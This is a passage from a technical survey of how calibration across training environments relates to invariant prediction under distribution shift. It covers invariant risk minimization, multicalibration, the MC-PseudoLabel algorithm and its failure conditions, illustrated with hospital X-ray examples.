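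Calibration in every training environment does not guarantee invariance when there are too few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if there are no more environments than spurious features, and the environments' means are linearly independent, some combination of spurious features has the same ratio of mean to variance in every training environment, which makes it indistinguishable from a stable feature on the training data. Adding this combination to the stable features gives a classifier that satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower loss than the best classifier without spurious features. The classifier outputs the correct conditional probability in every training environment, so it is calibrated in all of them and a penalty on miscalibration cannot rule it out.

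They checked the threshold with simulated data containing three stable and six spurious features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy with the stable features alone and 99.8% with all nine. With up to six training environments, IRM behaved like ordinary training and failed badly when they reversed the spurious correlations. With more than six, it came close to the classifier that uses only the stable features, but it often collapsed to the ordinary solution unless they tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

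### What is proved, and for which models

The theorems assume linear predictors, Gaussian data and exact knowledge of each environment's distribution, which would require infinitely many patients from every hospital. None of these assumptions holds for a neural network trained on X-rays. There may also be too few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have fewer environments than stable features, and far fewer environments than spurious features. Wald and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their theory and present the theorems "more as a motivation rather than a full justification" for using multi-domain calibration in practice. Lemma 1 does not have these limits, but it applies only to the training environments.

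Going beyond linear models has proved difficult. Arjovsky and colleagues report that they tried without success to define general position for nonlinear representations and prove that it almost always holds.

Kamath and colleagues obtained a positive result for a different kind of problem, in which the inputs and labels take finitely many values. The environments depend on a parameter $\theta$, such as the strength of a spurious correlation. The probability of each combination of input and label must be an analytic function of $\theta$, so its values on any small interval determine it everywhere. Then, for almost every choice of two or more training environments, a predictor that satisfies the full IRM condition in those environments satisfies it in every environment. With squared loss, a predictor satisfies this condition exactly when it is calibrated, so the result applies to multi-domain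 calibration.

Two environments are enough here because a predictor on finitely many inputs can group those inputs in only finitely many ways, and each grouping either has the same label frequencies in all environments or has different frequencies in almost any pair. In the Gaussian example, by contrast, the weights vary continuously, so they could be set to 2.37 and 0.67 to make the predictor calibrated in both North and South.

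The analytic dependence on $\theta$ is essential. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, whose probabilities are continuous but not analytic in $\theta$. Training on every environment with $\theta$ below 1/4 does not identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family. In this case, even infinitely many training environments give no information about how the data change above 1/4.

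## Theory: invariance as multicalibration of one pooled predictor

Multi-domain calibration can also be described as calibration of a single predictor on pooled data from all hospitals, checked under several weightings of the patients. If one weighting makes the pooled data match the population of hospital A and another makes it match that of hospital B, a predictor calibrated under both weightings is calibrated at both hospitals. Calibration under many weightings is called multicalibration, an idea from research on fairness. It leads to guarantees for predictors that are only roughly calibrated, and to a training method that consists of ordinary regressions.

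### Multicalibration and its origin in fairness

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) consider a bank that predicts whether people will repay a mortgage. Suppose that members of some community are, on average, unlikely to repay. If the bank assigns every member the community's average repayment rate, its predictions are calibrated on that community, but it turns away the members who would have repaid. Calibration on a few large groups, such as those defined by race or gender, does not prevent this. Calibration on every conceivable subgroup would prevent it, but that amounts to perfect prediction, which cannot be learned from a small sample.

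Their compromise is to fix a collection of subgroups, possibly overlapping, that simple computations can identify from the data, such as all groups defined by four attributes. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated on every group in the collection. Dwork, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe such a score as one that "means the same thing" whichever groups a person belongs to. The requirement can always be met, because the true probability of the outcome given the inputs is multicalibrated for every collection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that post-processing can make any predictor multicalibrated without increasing its squared distance from the true probabilities.

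Later definitions replace membership of a group with a weight. A grouping function $h$ assigns each input $x$ a number, and $f$ is multicalibrated over a set $\mathcal{H}$ of such functions if, for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\mathbb{E}[h(X)\,(Y-f(X))\mid f(X)]=0.$$

If $h$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this is calibration on that group. Other weights describe a population in which some kinds of patients are more common.

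### Reweighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, only the mix of patients changes. Let $S$ be the source population, which supplied the training data, and $T$ the target, a new hospital. The density ratio $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ tells us how much to weight each source patient. If 20% of patients at the source and 40% at the target smoke, and nothing else differs, each smoker counts double and each non-smoker counts 0.75. For any score $v$,

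$$\mathbb{E}_S[w(X)(Y-v)\mid f(X)=v]=r(v)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_T[Y\mid f(X)=v]-v\bigr),$$

where $r(v)$ is the frequency of the score at the target divided by its frequency at the source. If $w$ belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, the left side is zero, so $f$ is calibrated at the target even though the target supplied no data.

This use of multicalibration comes from *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022). Its main theorem concerns a simpler quantity, the average outcome in the target population. The theorem needs only multiaccuracy, a weaker property in which the weighted errors average to zero over all scores together. Propensity scoring, the usual way to estimate this average, requires estimating new weights for every target. Kim and colleagues prove that one multicalibrated predictor does almost as well on all targets. Its error exceeds that of propensity scoring by at most the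 multicalibration error plus a term for how poorly the available weights describe the shift.

They tested this on two US health surveys, using data from one (the source) to estimate 15-year mortality in the other (the target). Mortality was 27.67% in the source and 17.57% in the target, mainly because the groups the surveys sampled differed in size. The table gives errors in percentage points for the whole target and for two subgroups.

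| Method | Everyone | Hispanic | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source average | 10.10 | 8.20 | 4.22 |
| Propensity scoring | 2.37 | 1.73 | 3.53 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | 2.91 | 0.51 |
| Random forest, multicalibrated | 0.52 | 1.55 | 2.19 |

Multicalibration roughly halved the random forest's error overall but increased it for the oldest group. The benefit also depends on the choice of grouping functions. In a second experiment, on voter turnout, Kim and colleagues simulated different kinds of shift. A predictor multicalibrated with decision trees stayed accurate when a decision tree described the shift, but had considerable error when a logistic model did. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) likewise conclude from a more general theory that the benefit depends on how well the set of functions represents the density ratios. They also find that enforcing multicalibration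 can raise the ordinary loss, and that stopping early limits the increase.

Under covariate shift, *HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) extends the approach to prediction intervals, and *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability* (Ye and Li, 2024) extends it to survival times. The strongest result is in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which proves that multicalibration over a rich enough set of functions makes a predictor's accuracy nearly optimal at every target. However, for a predictor with ten distinct scores to come within 0.03 of the lowest possible squared error, the theorem requires a multicalibration error below $4\times10^{-17}$, which is too small to verify with any dataset.

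### Grouping functions that depend on the diagnosis

A technician's mark violates the assumption of covariate shift, because patients with the same X-ray have different risks at different hospitals. This change in how labels depend on inputs is called concept shift.

One response is to bound the harm. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, assumes that the learner has unlabelled data from the target. For a classifier $h$ and a set $\mathcal{F}$ of comparison rules, he defines the shift multiaccuracy error as

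$$\text{SMAE}(\mathcal{F},h)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\bigl(\Pr_{\text{test}}[h(X)\ne f(X)]-\Pr_{\text{train}}[Y\ne f(X)]\bigr).$$

The classifier's test error is at most this quantity plus $\lambda$, the lowest sum of training and test error that any single rule in $\mathcal{F}$ achieves. This holds because if $h$ is wrong on a test case, then either $h$ disagrees with $f$ or $f$ is wrong. The result improves on the standard bound, which has an additional term for the best training error. But estimating $\lambda$ requires test labels, and concept shift makes $\lambda$ large.

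In the earlier example, the shadow matches the diagnosis for 75% of patients everywhere, while the mark matches it for 80% in the pooled training data but only 30% at the new hospital C. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only the shadow rule and the mark rule, $\lambda$ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The two rules disagree on 60% of patients at C, so the shift multiaccuracy error is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 for the mark rule and 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 for the shadow rule. Choosing the rule with the lower error would select the mark rule, which is wrong for 70% of patients at C. Unlabelled X-rays can show that the two features now disagree more often, but not which one has stopped working.

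Wu and colleagues instead use the differences between training hospitals, as invariant risk minimization does. Multicalibration in its original form cannot detect these differences. If the mark is the only feature, the earlier rule that outputs 80% for marked patients and 20% for the rest is the best predictor given the inputs, so it is multicalibrated over every function of them. Turning the pooled data into hospital A requires weights that also depend on the diagnosis:

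| Patients | Pooled share | Share at A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, ill | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.125 |
| Marked, healthy | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Unmarked, ill | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Unmarked, healthy | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.125 |

A weight that depends only on the input would be equal in the first two rows, so the illness rate of marked patients would stay at 80%. The weights in the table raise it to 90%, so the score of 0.8 fails the check. Wu and colleagues therefore use joint grouping functions $h(x,y)$, which depend on both the input and the label. The function for hospital $e$ is the density ratio $h_e(x,y)=p_e(x,y)/p_S(x,y)$, where $S$ is now the pooled population.

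### How much a remapping could still gain

Real predictors are never exactly calibrated, so Wu and colleagues define an approximate version. For a predictor $f$ and grouping function $h$, let

$$K_2(f,h,P_S)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim f(X)}\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[h(X,Y)(Y-v)\mid f(X)=v]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The inner expectation is the weighted error at one score, and the outer expectation averages the square of that error over the pooled distribution of scores. The predictor is $\alpha$-approximately multicalibrated over $\mathcal{H}$ if $K_2\le\alpha$ for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$.

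Their Theorem 3.1 considers a set of possible target distributions and assumes that $\mathcal{H}$ contains the density ratio of each. If $f$ is $\alpha$-approximately multicalibrated over $\mathcal{H}$, then for every target $P$ in the set, with $R_P$ the mean squared error there,

$$R_P(f)\le\inf_{g}R_P(g\circ f)+2\sqrt{\alpha}.$$

The infimum is over all remappings $g$ of the score, including one fitted to the target's labels. So even recalibrating with unlimited labelled data from the target could lower the squared error by at most $2\sqrt\alpha$.

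The proof has three steps. First, replace the square in $K_2$ by an absolute value and call the result $K_1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $K_1\le\sqrt{K_2}\le\sqrt\alpha$. Second, weighting the pooled data by the density ratio of $P$ reproduces $P$, so $K_1$ equals the ordinary average calibration error at $P$. Third, a remapping $g$ changes each score $v$ by some amount $\eta(v)$ between −1 and 1, and expanding the square gives

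$$R_P(g\circ f)=R_P(f)-2\,\mathbb{E}_P[(Y-f(X))\,\eta(f(X))]+\mathbb{E}_P[\eta(f(X))^2].$$

The middle term can lower the loss by at most $2K_1$, and the last term can only raise it.

In the earlier example, patients with a score of 0.9 had illness rates of 0.85 at the first hospital and 0.95 at the second. If the two hospitals are equally large and every patient has this score, the weighted error is −0.05 for the first hospital and 0.05 for the second, so $\alpha=0.05^2=0.0025$ and the bound is $2\times0.05=0.1$. The actual gain from recalibrating at either hospital is only 0.0025, one fortieth of the bound.

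The bound is loose here because the proof discards the term $\mathbb{E}_P[\eta^2]$. The square root is still necessary, because a score can be badly wrong at a hospital that rarely assigns it. Suppose two hospitals have equally many patients. The first gives 1% of its patients a score of 0.1, and 90% of them are ill. The second gives 99% of its patients the same score, and 10% of them are ill. All other scores are correct. Recalibration would lower the first hospital's squared error by $0.01\times0.8^2=0.0064$. In the pooled data, half of all patients have this score, but the first hospital's weights on them average only 0.02, so $\alpha=0.5\times(0.02\times0.8)^2=0.000128$. The gain from recalibration is therefore 50 times $\alpha$, while the bound of 0.023 is only about 3.5 times the gain.

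### Equivalence with invariance

Theorem 3.4 of Wu and colleagues links this to the representation $\Phi$ of invariant risk minimization. They call a predictor $g^*\circ\Phi$ $\delta$-approximately invariant if, at every training hospital, no other function of $\Phi$ has a squared error lower by more than $\delta$. Let $\mathcal{H}$ contain the density ratio of each training hospital. The theorem has two parts:

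- If $g^*\circ\Phi$ is $\alpha$-approximately multicalibrated over $\mathcal{H}$ and $g^*$ is one-to-one, it is $2\sqrt\alpha$-approximately invariant.
- If $g^*\circ\Phi$ is $\delta$-approximately invariant, it is $\sqrt{\delta/D}$-approximately multicalibrated over $\mathcal{H}$, where $D$ is the smallest hospital's share of the pooled data.

The first part requires $g^*$ to be one-to-one because otherwise $\Phi$ could contain information that the score loses. For example, a classifier that outputs 50% for every patient can be calibrated at every hospital, but if $\Phi$ is the entire X-ray, other functions of $\Phi$ predict better.

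The two properties coincide when $\alpha=\delta=0$. For approximate versions, each direction loses precision. In the example with scores of 0.9, $\delta$ is 0.0025 and $D$ is 1/2, so the second part bounds the multicalibration error by 0.071, but the actual error is 0.0025. Because no density ratio can exceed $1/D$, a direct calculation gives a bound of $\delta/D$, which is 0.005 here and is smaller than the published bound whenever $\delta<D$.

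Lemma 1 of Wald and colleagues covers only exact calibration. The new theorem extends it to approximate calibration, which is all we can establish from finite data. Any distribution with a density ratio can take the place of a hospital, so the guarantee also applies to targets that supplied no data, provided that $\mathcal{H}$ contains their ratios.

Exact calibration at the training hospitals guarantees calibration at some new ones. Wu and colleagues prove that the functions over which a predictor is exactly multicalibrated form a linear space, so they include all weighted sums of the training hospitals' density ratios, even with negative weights. The distribution at hospital C is three times the distribution at B minus twice the distribution at A, so the mark matches the diagnosis for $3\times70\%-2\times90\%=30\%$ of patients there. Any predictor exactly calibrated at A and B is therefore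 calibrated at C, even though the mark's correlation with the diagnosis is reversed. If the predictor is only approximately calibrated, the error can grow fivefold, because the absolute values of the weights 3 and −2 sum to 5. In the Gaussian example, no weighted sum of the distributions at North and South gives the distribution at East, which is why a classifier that used the mark could be calibrated at North and South but not at East.

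### The cost of too many grouping functions

A larger $\mathcal{H}$ protects against more shifts, but fewer predictors satisfy the requirement. The best predictor $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ always satisfies it when $\mathcal{H}$ contains only functions of the inputs, but there may be no useful predictor that does when $\mathcal{H}$ contains joint functions.

The simplest case is $h(x,y)=y$, which gives weight only to patients who turn out to be ill. Calibration on them requires a score of 1, while ordinary calibration requires the score to match the illness rate among everyone who receives it. A predictor can satisfy both only if it knows every diagnosis in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had warned against judging predictions on groups that can be identified only afterwards. In their example, a forecaster gives a city a 0.8 chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them.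 The forecasts were too pessimistic for the two sunny days, but nobody could have identified those days beforehand.

Joint grouping functions are useful only without this kind of hindsight. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated predictor, the permissible functions are exactly those uncorrelated with the label among cases with the same score. Equivalently, they are the weighted sums of density ratios for distributions on which the predictor remains calibrated.

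For the best predictor based on a representation $\Phi$, the permissible functions divide into two sets. The first contains functions of $\Phi$ and the label, and multicalibration over it ensures a pooled loss no higher than that of this predictor. The second contains functions whose average given $\Phi$ and the label is constant, and multicalibration over it ensures invariance to any change in the other features, given $\Phi$ and the label. As $\Phi$ includes more features, the second set shrinks and the set of functions of $\Phi$ alone, which is enough to secure accuracy, grows, so choosing $\mathcal{H}$ means balancing accuracy against invariance.

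In the example of the shadow and the mark, the best predictor that uses both features has a squared error of 0.132 on the pooled data, compared with 0.188 for the best predictor that uses only the shadow. At hospital C, the shadow-only predictor's error is still 0.188, but the error of the predictor that uses both features rises to 0.336, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everyone.

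### The MC-PseudoLabel algorithm

MC-PseudoLabel, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, post-processes a trained model through repeated regressions. It needs the density ratios of the training hospitals, but estimating densities of X-rays directly would be very hard. Bayes' rule offers a way around this:

$$h_e(x,y)=\frac{p_e(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)}=\frac{P_S(e\mid x,y)}{P_S(e)}.$$

The numerator on the right is the probability that a patient with these data and this diagnosis came from hospital $e$, which an ordinary classifier can estimate. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

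1. Train an environment classifier to predict the hospital from $x$ and $y$. The grouping functions are all weighted sums of its output probabilities.
2. Start with a model $f_0$, such as one from ordinary training, and round its predictions to a limited number of values. The patients who share a value form a level set.
3. On each level set, use linear regression to predict the label from the hospital probabilities. If the score means the same thing at every hospital, these probabilities do not help.
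4. Take the fitted values as pseudolabels. They depend on the true label as well as the inputs, so they exist only for training data.
5. Train the model again to predict the pseudolabels from $x$ alone.
6. Repeat from the rounding step. Each round records how much lower the pseudolabels' squared error is than the model's. When this gap stops shrinking, return the last model before the final update.

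If the data have no environment labels, Wu and colleagues build a grouping function from the squared errors of a simple reference model, assuming that the model tends to make large errors on hidden minorities.

MC-PseudoLabel is derived from a boosting method for ordinary multicalibration. As *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes it, that method also splits the predictions into level sets and fits a regression on each. It then replaces the old predictions with the fitted ones and repeats this until the squared error stops improving. With joint grouping functions, the fitted values depend on a label that is unknown for new patients, so they can't replace the predictions and MC-PseudoLabel has to retrain the model. Unlike IRMv1, MC-PseudoLabel has no penalty weight to tune. It did well in Wu and colleagues' benchmark tests.

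### What is certified on stopping

The gap in the last step also bounds how far the returned model is from being multicalibrated. By Theorem 5.1, if the gap is at most $\alpha/B$, the model is $\alpha$-approximately multicalibrated over all grouping functions in the set whose square never exceeds $B$. With two equal hospitals, density ratios are at most 2, so $B=4$ is enough. If the gap is 0.0001, the model is therefore approximately multicalibrated with $\alpha=0.0004$, and by Theorem 3.1 recalibration at either hospital could lower the squared error by at most 0.04.

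The certificate applies to the data used in the regressions and to the estimated hospital probabilities, so errors in the environment classifier weaken it. It also concerns invariance rather than accuracy, so a model with constant output can pass.

The algorithm can stop without producing a certificate, as it does in the example of the shadow and the mark. The best pooled predictor has four scores, one for each combination of the two features, so all patients on a level set have identical inputs. Their hospital probabilities differ only by diagnosis, which lets the regression reproduce every diagnosis. The pseudolabels are then the original labels, and retraining returns the original model. The gap stays at 0.132, so the user can tell that the method has failed. Wu and colleagues describe the same behaviour for $h(x,y)=y$. They limit their analysis and experiments to numerical outcomes and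 leave classification to future work.

### What is proved about convergence

For grouping functions of the inputs alone, the squared error falls in every round, and the algorithm reaches $\alpha$-approximate multicalibration within $2B/\alpha$ rounds. With joint functions, the squared error can rise because giving up a spurious feature reduces accuracy on the training data. The usual convergence proof then fails, and Wu and colleagues give a replacement proof only for Gaussian data.

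The features are divided into $\Phi$, which the predictor should keep, and $\Psi$, which it should discard. The convergence result assumes that the features and the outcome are jointly Gaussian, that the grouping functions are the linear ones whose average is constant given $\Phi$ and the outcome, and that there is unlimited data and no rounding. Under these assumptions, the algorithm starts from $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi,\Psi]$ and converges to $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi]$. The error shrinks in proportion to $M^t$ after $t$ rounds, where $M$ is the fraction of the variance unexplained by $\Phi$ that $\Psi$ can explain. Convergence is therefore slower when the spurious correlation is stronger.

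Suppose the severity of an illness equals exposure to a toxin plus noise, and the size of a mark equals severity plus further noise. Exposure and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. The best predictor of severity is then half the exposure plus half the mark, and $M=1/2$. One suitable grouping function is the mark minus the severity, which is the noise in the mark. Regressing severity on the current prediction and this noise gives pseudolabels equal to 0.6 times exposure plus 0.6 times severity. Retraining replaces severity in the pseudolabels with its best estimate from the inputs, half the exposure plus half the mark, which gives weights of 0.9 on exposure and 0.3 on the mark.

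| Round | Weight on exposure | Weight on mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.03 |

The weights approach 1 and 0, so the predictor ends up using only exposure. But the theorem assumes grouping functions that already separate $\Phi$ from $\Psi$. In practice, these functions have to come from the environment classifier, and the density ratios it estimates are not linear even when every hospital's data are Gaussian.

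## Theory: conditions under which the argument fails

The argument from calibration to invariance depends on conditions that can easily fail in real hospitals. An X-ray may reveal which hospital took it. Illness may be more common at one hospital for reasons that the inputs do not record. There may be too few training hospitals, and a large network may memorize their patients. A classifier can then be calibrated at every training hospital even though it relies on a spurious feature, or miscalibrated even though it relies on a good one.

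### Inputs that reveal the hospital

In the earlier example, a technician's mark matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients at hospital A and 70% at hospital B. Suppose the X-ray also shows a metal token that differs between the hospitals. A classifier that reads the token can apply a separate rule at each:

| Hospital | Score if marked | Score if unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 |

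These scores are the true illness rates, so the classifier is calibrated at both hospitals. It is also invariant, but only because the definition compares hospitals at scores that occur in both, and these two share no scores. Its squared error is 0.15, compared with 0.188 for a classifier that uses only the shadow, so training would favour it. At hospital C, where the mark matches the diagnosis for only 30% of patients, its squared error is 0.37 if it treats the X-rays like those from B and 0.57 if it treats them like those from A. Both are worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for everyone.

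The formal definition of a spurious correlation does not exclude this classifier. The mark alone counts as spuriously correlated with the diagnosis, but the mark and the token together do not. The token already identifies the hospital, so knowing the hospital adds no further information about the diagnosis.

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* contains the general version of this point. For any representation $\Phi$ and group $A$, the predictor $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi(X),A]$ is calibrated in every group. Here $\Phi$ can be the mark alone. The paper also gives a bound for the earlier result that a low enough loss brings calibration. For squared loss, the average calibration gap of any score $f$ is at most

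$$4\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(f)-\mathcal{L}^*},$$

where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the best predictor that knows both the inputs and the group. An excess loss of 0.0001, for example, limits the gap to 0.04. A powerful network that recognizes the hospital, as one of Zech and colleagues' networks did, can approach $\mathcal{L}^*$ through ordinary training, so its calibration is no evidence that it ignores the mark.

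The problem does not arise in Theorem 1 of Wald and colleagues, which assumes Gaussian features. Every score then occurs at every hospital, so calibration at each score can be compared across hospitals.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed the same weakness in IRM. They coloured images of handwritten digits and trained networks to classify 0–4 as "low" and 5–9 as "high", after flipping 25% of the labels. Images labelled "high" were usually red in both training environments. Images labelled "low" were usually green in the first environment and blue in the second, so the colour indicated both the label and the environment. When more than 75% of images had the usual colour for their label, IRM's accuracy in a new environment fell sharply.

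In this dataset, 90% of images in the first environment and 10% in the second are labeled "low", so a network could output 0.9 for every image in the first and 0.1 for every image in the second. It would be calibrated in both and 90% accurate without using the digit. These shares also mean that the digit is not a stable feature. If 75% of low digits and 25% of high digits were labeled "low" in each environment, the overall share of "low" labels would have to be between 25% and 75%.

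Balancing the labels within each environment removes this complication, but IRM still failed. Suppose 90% of the images in a balanced version have the usual colour. A green image is then labelled "low" 95% of the time in the first environment and 50% in the second, which violates invariance. But only 5% of the images in the second environment are green, so the violation has little effect on a penalty averaged over images.

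As a remedy, Guo, Zhang and colleagues add a second penalty, which makes the representations of images with the same label overlap across environments. They report a significant improvement over IRM on their dataset. Measuring calibration at a hospital left out of training is another safeguard, because the classifier has learned no rule for that hospital's token.

### Changing prevalence

Theorem 1 also assumes that the share of ill patients is the same at every hospital. Consider a laboratory test that is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones everywhere. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 9, but the resulting probability depends on how common the illness was to begin with:

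| Share of patients | Hospital with 50% ill | Hospital with 10% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, among those who test positive | 90% | 50% |
| Ill, among those who test negative | 10% | 1.2% |
| Positive, among the ill | 90% | 90% |
| Positive, among the healthy | 10% | 10% |

The test works equally well at both hospitals, but no classifier based on it alone can be calibrated at both. Even a constant score fails, because the overall illness rates differ. If the inputs also include a hospital token, a classifier can easily be calibrated at both by combining the token with the test. Requiring calibration then favours classifiers that recognize the hospital, which is the behaviour that caused trouble in the previous example.

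The effect can be large. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. If nothing else in the images explained this difference, a finding that multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 9 would correspond to a risk of 82% at Mount Sinai and 10% at NIH.

Wald and colleagues' causal graph has no arrow from the hospital to the diagnosis, so any difference in prevalence between hospitals must come from recorded causes such as smoking. A classifier that uses those causes along with the test can then be calibrated at every hospital. The assumption fails when the causes are missing from the data, for example when one hospital receives sicker patients through referrals that the data don't record.

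In fairness research, this is the conflict between calibration and "separation", which requires the score to be independent of the group given the outcome. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* recounts that both can hold exactly only in special cases, such as equal prevalence or perfect prediction. It adds that any score with a loss close to $\mathcal{L}^*$ must violate separation, by an amount that grows with the differences in prevalence. In the example, a calibrated classifier that knows the hospital gives ill patients an average score of 0.82 at the first hospital and 0.45 at the second.

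Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, propose a condition that resembles separation. IRM compares the average label for a given output. They compare the average output for a given label:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Y=y,E=i]=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Y=y,E=j].$$

This condition is called MRI, for "Mirror Reflected IRM". The laboratory test satisfies it, as the last two rows of the table show. In the practical version, MRI-v1, the labels are 1 and −1, and only $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,Y]$ has to be equal across environments.

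For linear predictors, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 discards all spurious features if there are more training environments than spurious features. The proof does not need Gaussian noise. Stable features contribute the same amount to $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,Y]$ everywhere, so the spurious weights must satisfy

$$w_{\text{sp}}^\top\bigl(\mathbb{E}_i[X_{\text{sp}}Y]-\mathbb{E}_j[X_{\text{sp}}Y]\bigr)=0$$

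for every pair of environments. If these differences point in enough directions, only $w_{\text{sp}}=0$ is possible. In the earlier example of North and South hospitals, with weight $u$ on the shadow and $v$ on the mark's brightness, the condition is $u+v=u+2v$, which gives $v=0$ immediately. Calibration at the same two hospitals had allowed the classifier with weights 2.37 and 0.67.

MRI-v1 also has limitations, because it compares only averages. If the brightness had the same mean at both hospitals but a different variance, MRI-v1 would allow any weight on the mark, while calibration would force the weight to zero. Its guarantee also assumes equal prevalence across hospitals. For example, if $f$ is 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,Y]$ is 0.4 at the hospital where 50% of patients are ill and 0 at the one where 10% are. Giving ill and healthy patients equal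 total weight within each hospital would solve the prevalence problem.

More fundamentally, the full MRI condition can reject stable causes. Suppose 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers are ill at every hospital, but 20% of patients smoke at one hospital and 40% at another. Smokers then make up 43% of the ill at the first hospital and 67% at the second, so the condition rejects smoking even though its effect on illness never changes. Calibration accepts smoking but can reject the laboratory test. Choosing between the two conditions requires knowing whether the useful features are causes or effects of the label, and part of calibration's appeal was that it didn't require this knowledge.

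### Noise that differs between environments

Measurement error can also differ between hospitals. In *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) study a problem with two features and labels of ±1. The stable feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the spurious one matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. They add noise to both features, with a different mean and variance in each environment. With the strongest possible penalty, IRMv1 outputs zero for every input and has a loss of 0.5, compared with 0.1805 for the best predictor that uses only the stable feature.

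This happens because the best coefficient on the stable feature depends on the noise: it equals 0.8 divided by one plus the average squared noise. The coefficient is 0.762 in the first environment and 0.777 in the second, so no single non-zero coefficient satisfies the penalty in both. Jin and colleagues instead penalize differences in the covariance between output and label. Independent noise does not affect this covariance, and their method, ICorr, recovers the stable feature. However, ICorr does not solve the problem of changing prevalence, because the covariance between the laboratory test and the diagnosis at the hospital where 10% are ill is only 36% of its value at the hospital where 50% are ill.

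The failure in this example comes more from restricting predictors to be linear than from calibration itself. The noise is so small that a nonlinear classifier could round each reading to 1 or −1 and be calibrated in both environments. Larger noise would be an obstacle even for nonlinear classifiers. If a blurry scanner made the stable feature correct for 70% of patients at one hospital and a sharp one made it correct for 90% at another, no single function of that feature could be useful and also calibrated at both hospitals.

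### Too few hospitals

A combination of spurious features can look stable when there are too few training hospitals. Suppose X-rays carry two technicians' marks whose brightness varies independently with variance 1. For ill patients, the left and right marks have mean brightness 2 and 1 at the first hospital and 1 and 2 at the second. For healthy patients, the signs are reversed. Neither mark is stable, but their sum has mean ±3 and variance 2 at both hospitals. A classifier based on the sum can therefore be calibrated and 98.3% accurate at both. At a new hospital where the mean brightnesses are swapped between ill and healthy patients, its accuracy is 1.7%.

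Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a classifier that uses no stable features can satisfy the IRM constraint and still make fewer errors than the best classifier based on stable features. It makes fewer errors in every training environment where the combination of spurious features separates the classes more clearly than the stable features do, unless the classes are very unbalanced. In their numerical examples, this remained possible until the number of environments was roughly the number of spurious features minus the number of stable ones. The classifier is also calibrated in every training environment, so the result applies fully to calibration.

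### Nonlinear classifiers

In the linear case, enough training environments solve the problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers, because a nonlinear classifier can behave well on data like the training data and nowhere else. They draw a ball around the average spurious features of each class in each training environment. Their classifier uses only stable features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all features, exactly as a classifier from ordinary training would.

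With many features, the balls can contain nearly all the training patients and almost none from a new hospital. For example, with 1,000 independent spurious features of variance 1, a typical patient lies about $\sqrt{1000}\approx31.6$ from the average of their own class and hospital. By the theorem's bound, fewer than 3 training patients in 100 trillion lie outside balls of radius 38.7. If the average of every spurious feature at a new hospital is 1.5 standard deviations away from all the training averages, its patients lie about 57 from the nearest centre, so the classifier uses the spurious features for practically all of them. If the new hospital also reverses the spurious correlations strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%.

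This construction is also a problem for calibration. At the training hospitals, the classifier differs from the ideal one only on patients outside the balls, so its calibration error is of the same order as the tiny share of such patients, too small to detect in any realistic sample. The theorem proves that such a classifier exists but leaves largely open whether training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that training would often favor it, since using all the features lowers the loss outside the balls. But so few patients fall there that this reduction is also undetectable. Which classifier emerges would depend on the inductive biases of the network and its training algorithm, which the theorem does not address.

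Even when the training environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor, an invariant predictor with low training loss can perform poorly in other environments. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which almost any two environments identify all the invariant predictors, which include $0.3x_1$ and $0.3x_2$. If the training environments all come from one part of the range, $0.3x_2$ has the lower training loss of the two, but in the worst environment it is no better than predicting zero. It remains calibrated there but loses its sharpness because $x_2$ is almost always zero.

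### How many environments and patients are needed

Recent theory on this question concerns ordinary training rather than calibration. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) reviews several results. In some, more training environments improve generalization, while in another, generalization depends on how much the environments differ, so a few very different ones can be enough. This last result fits the Gaussian examples, in which adding hospitals on the same line as North and South did not help.

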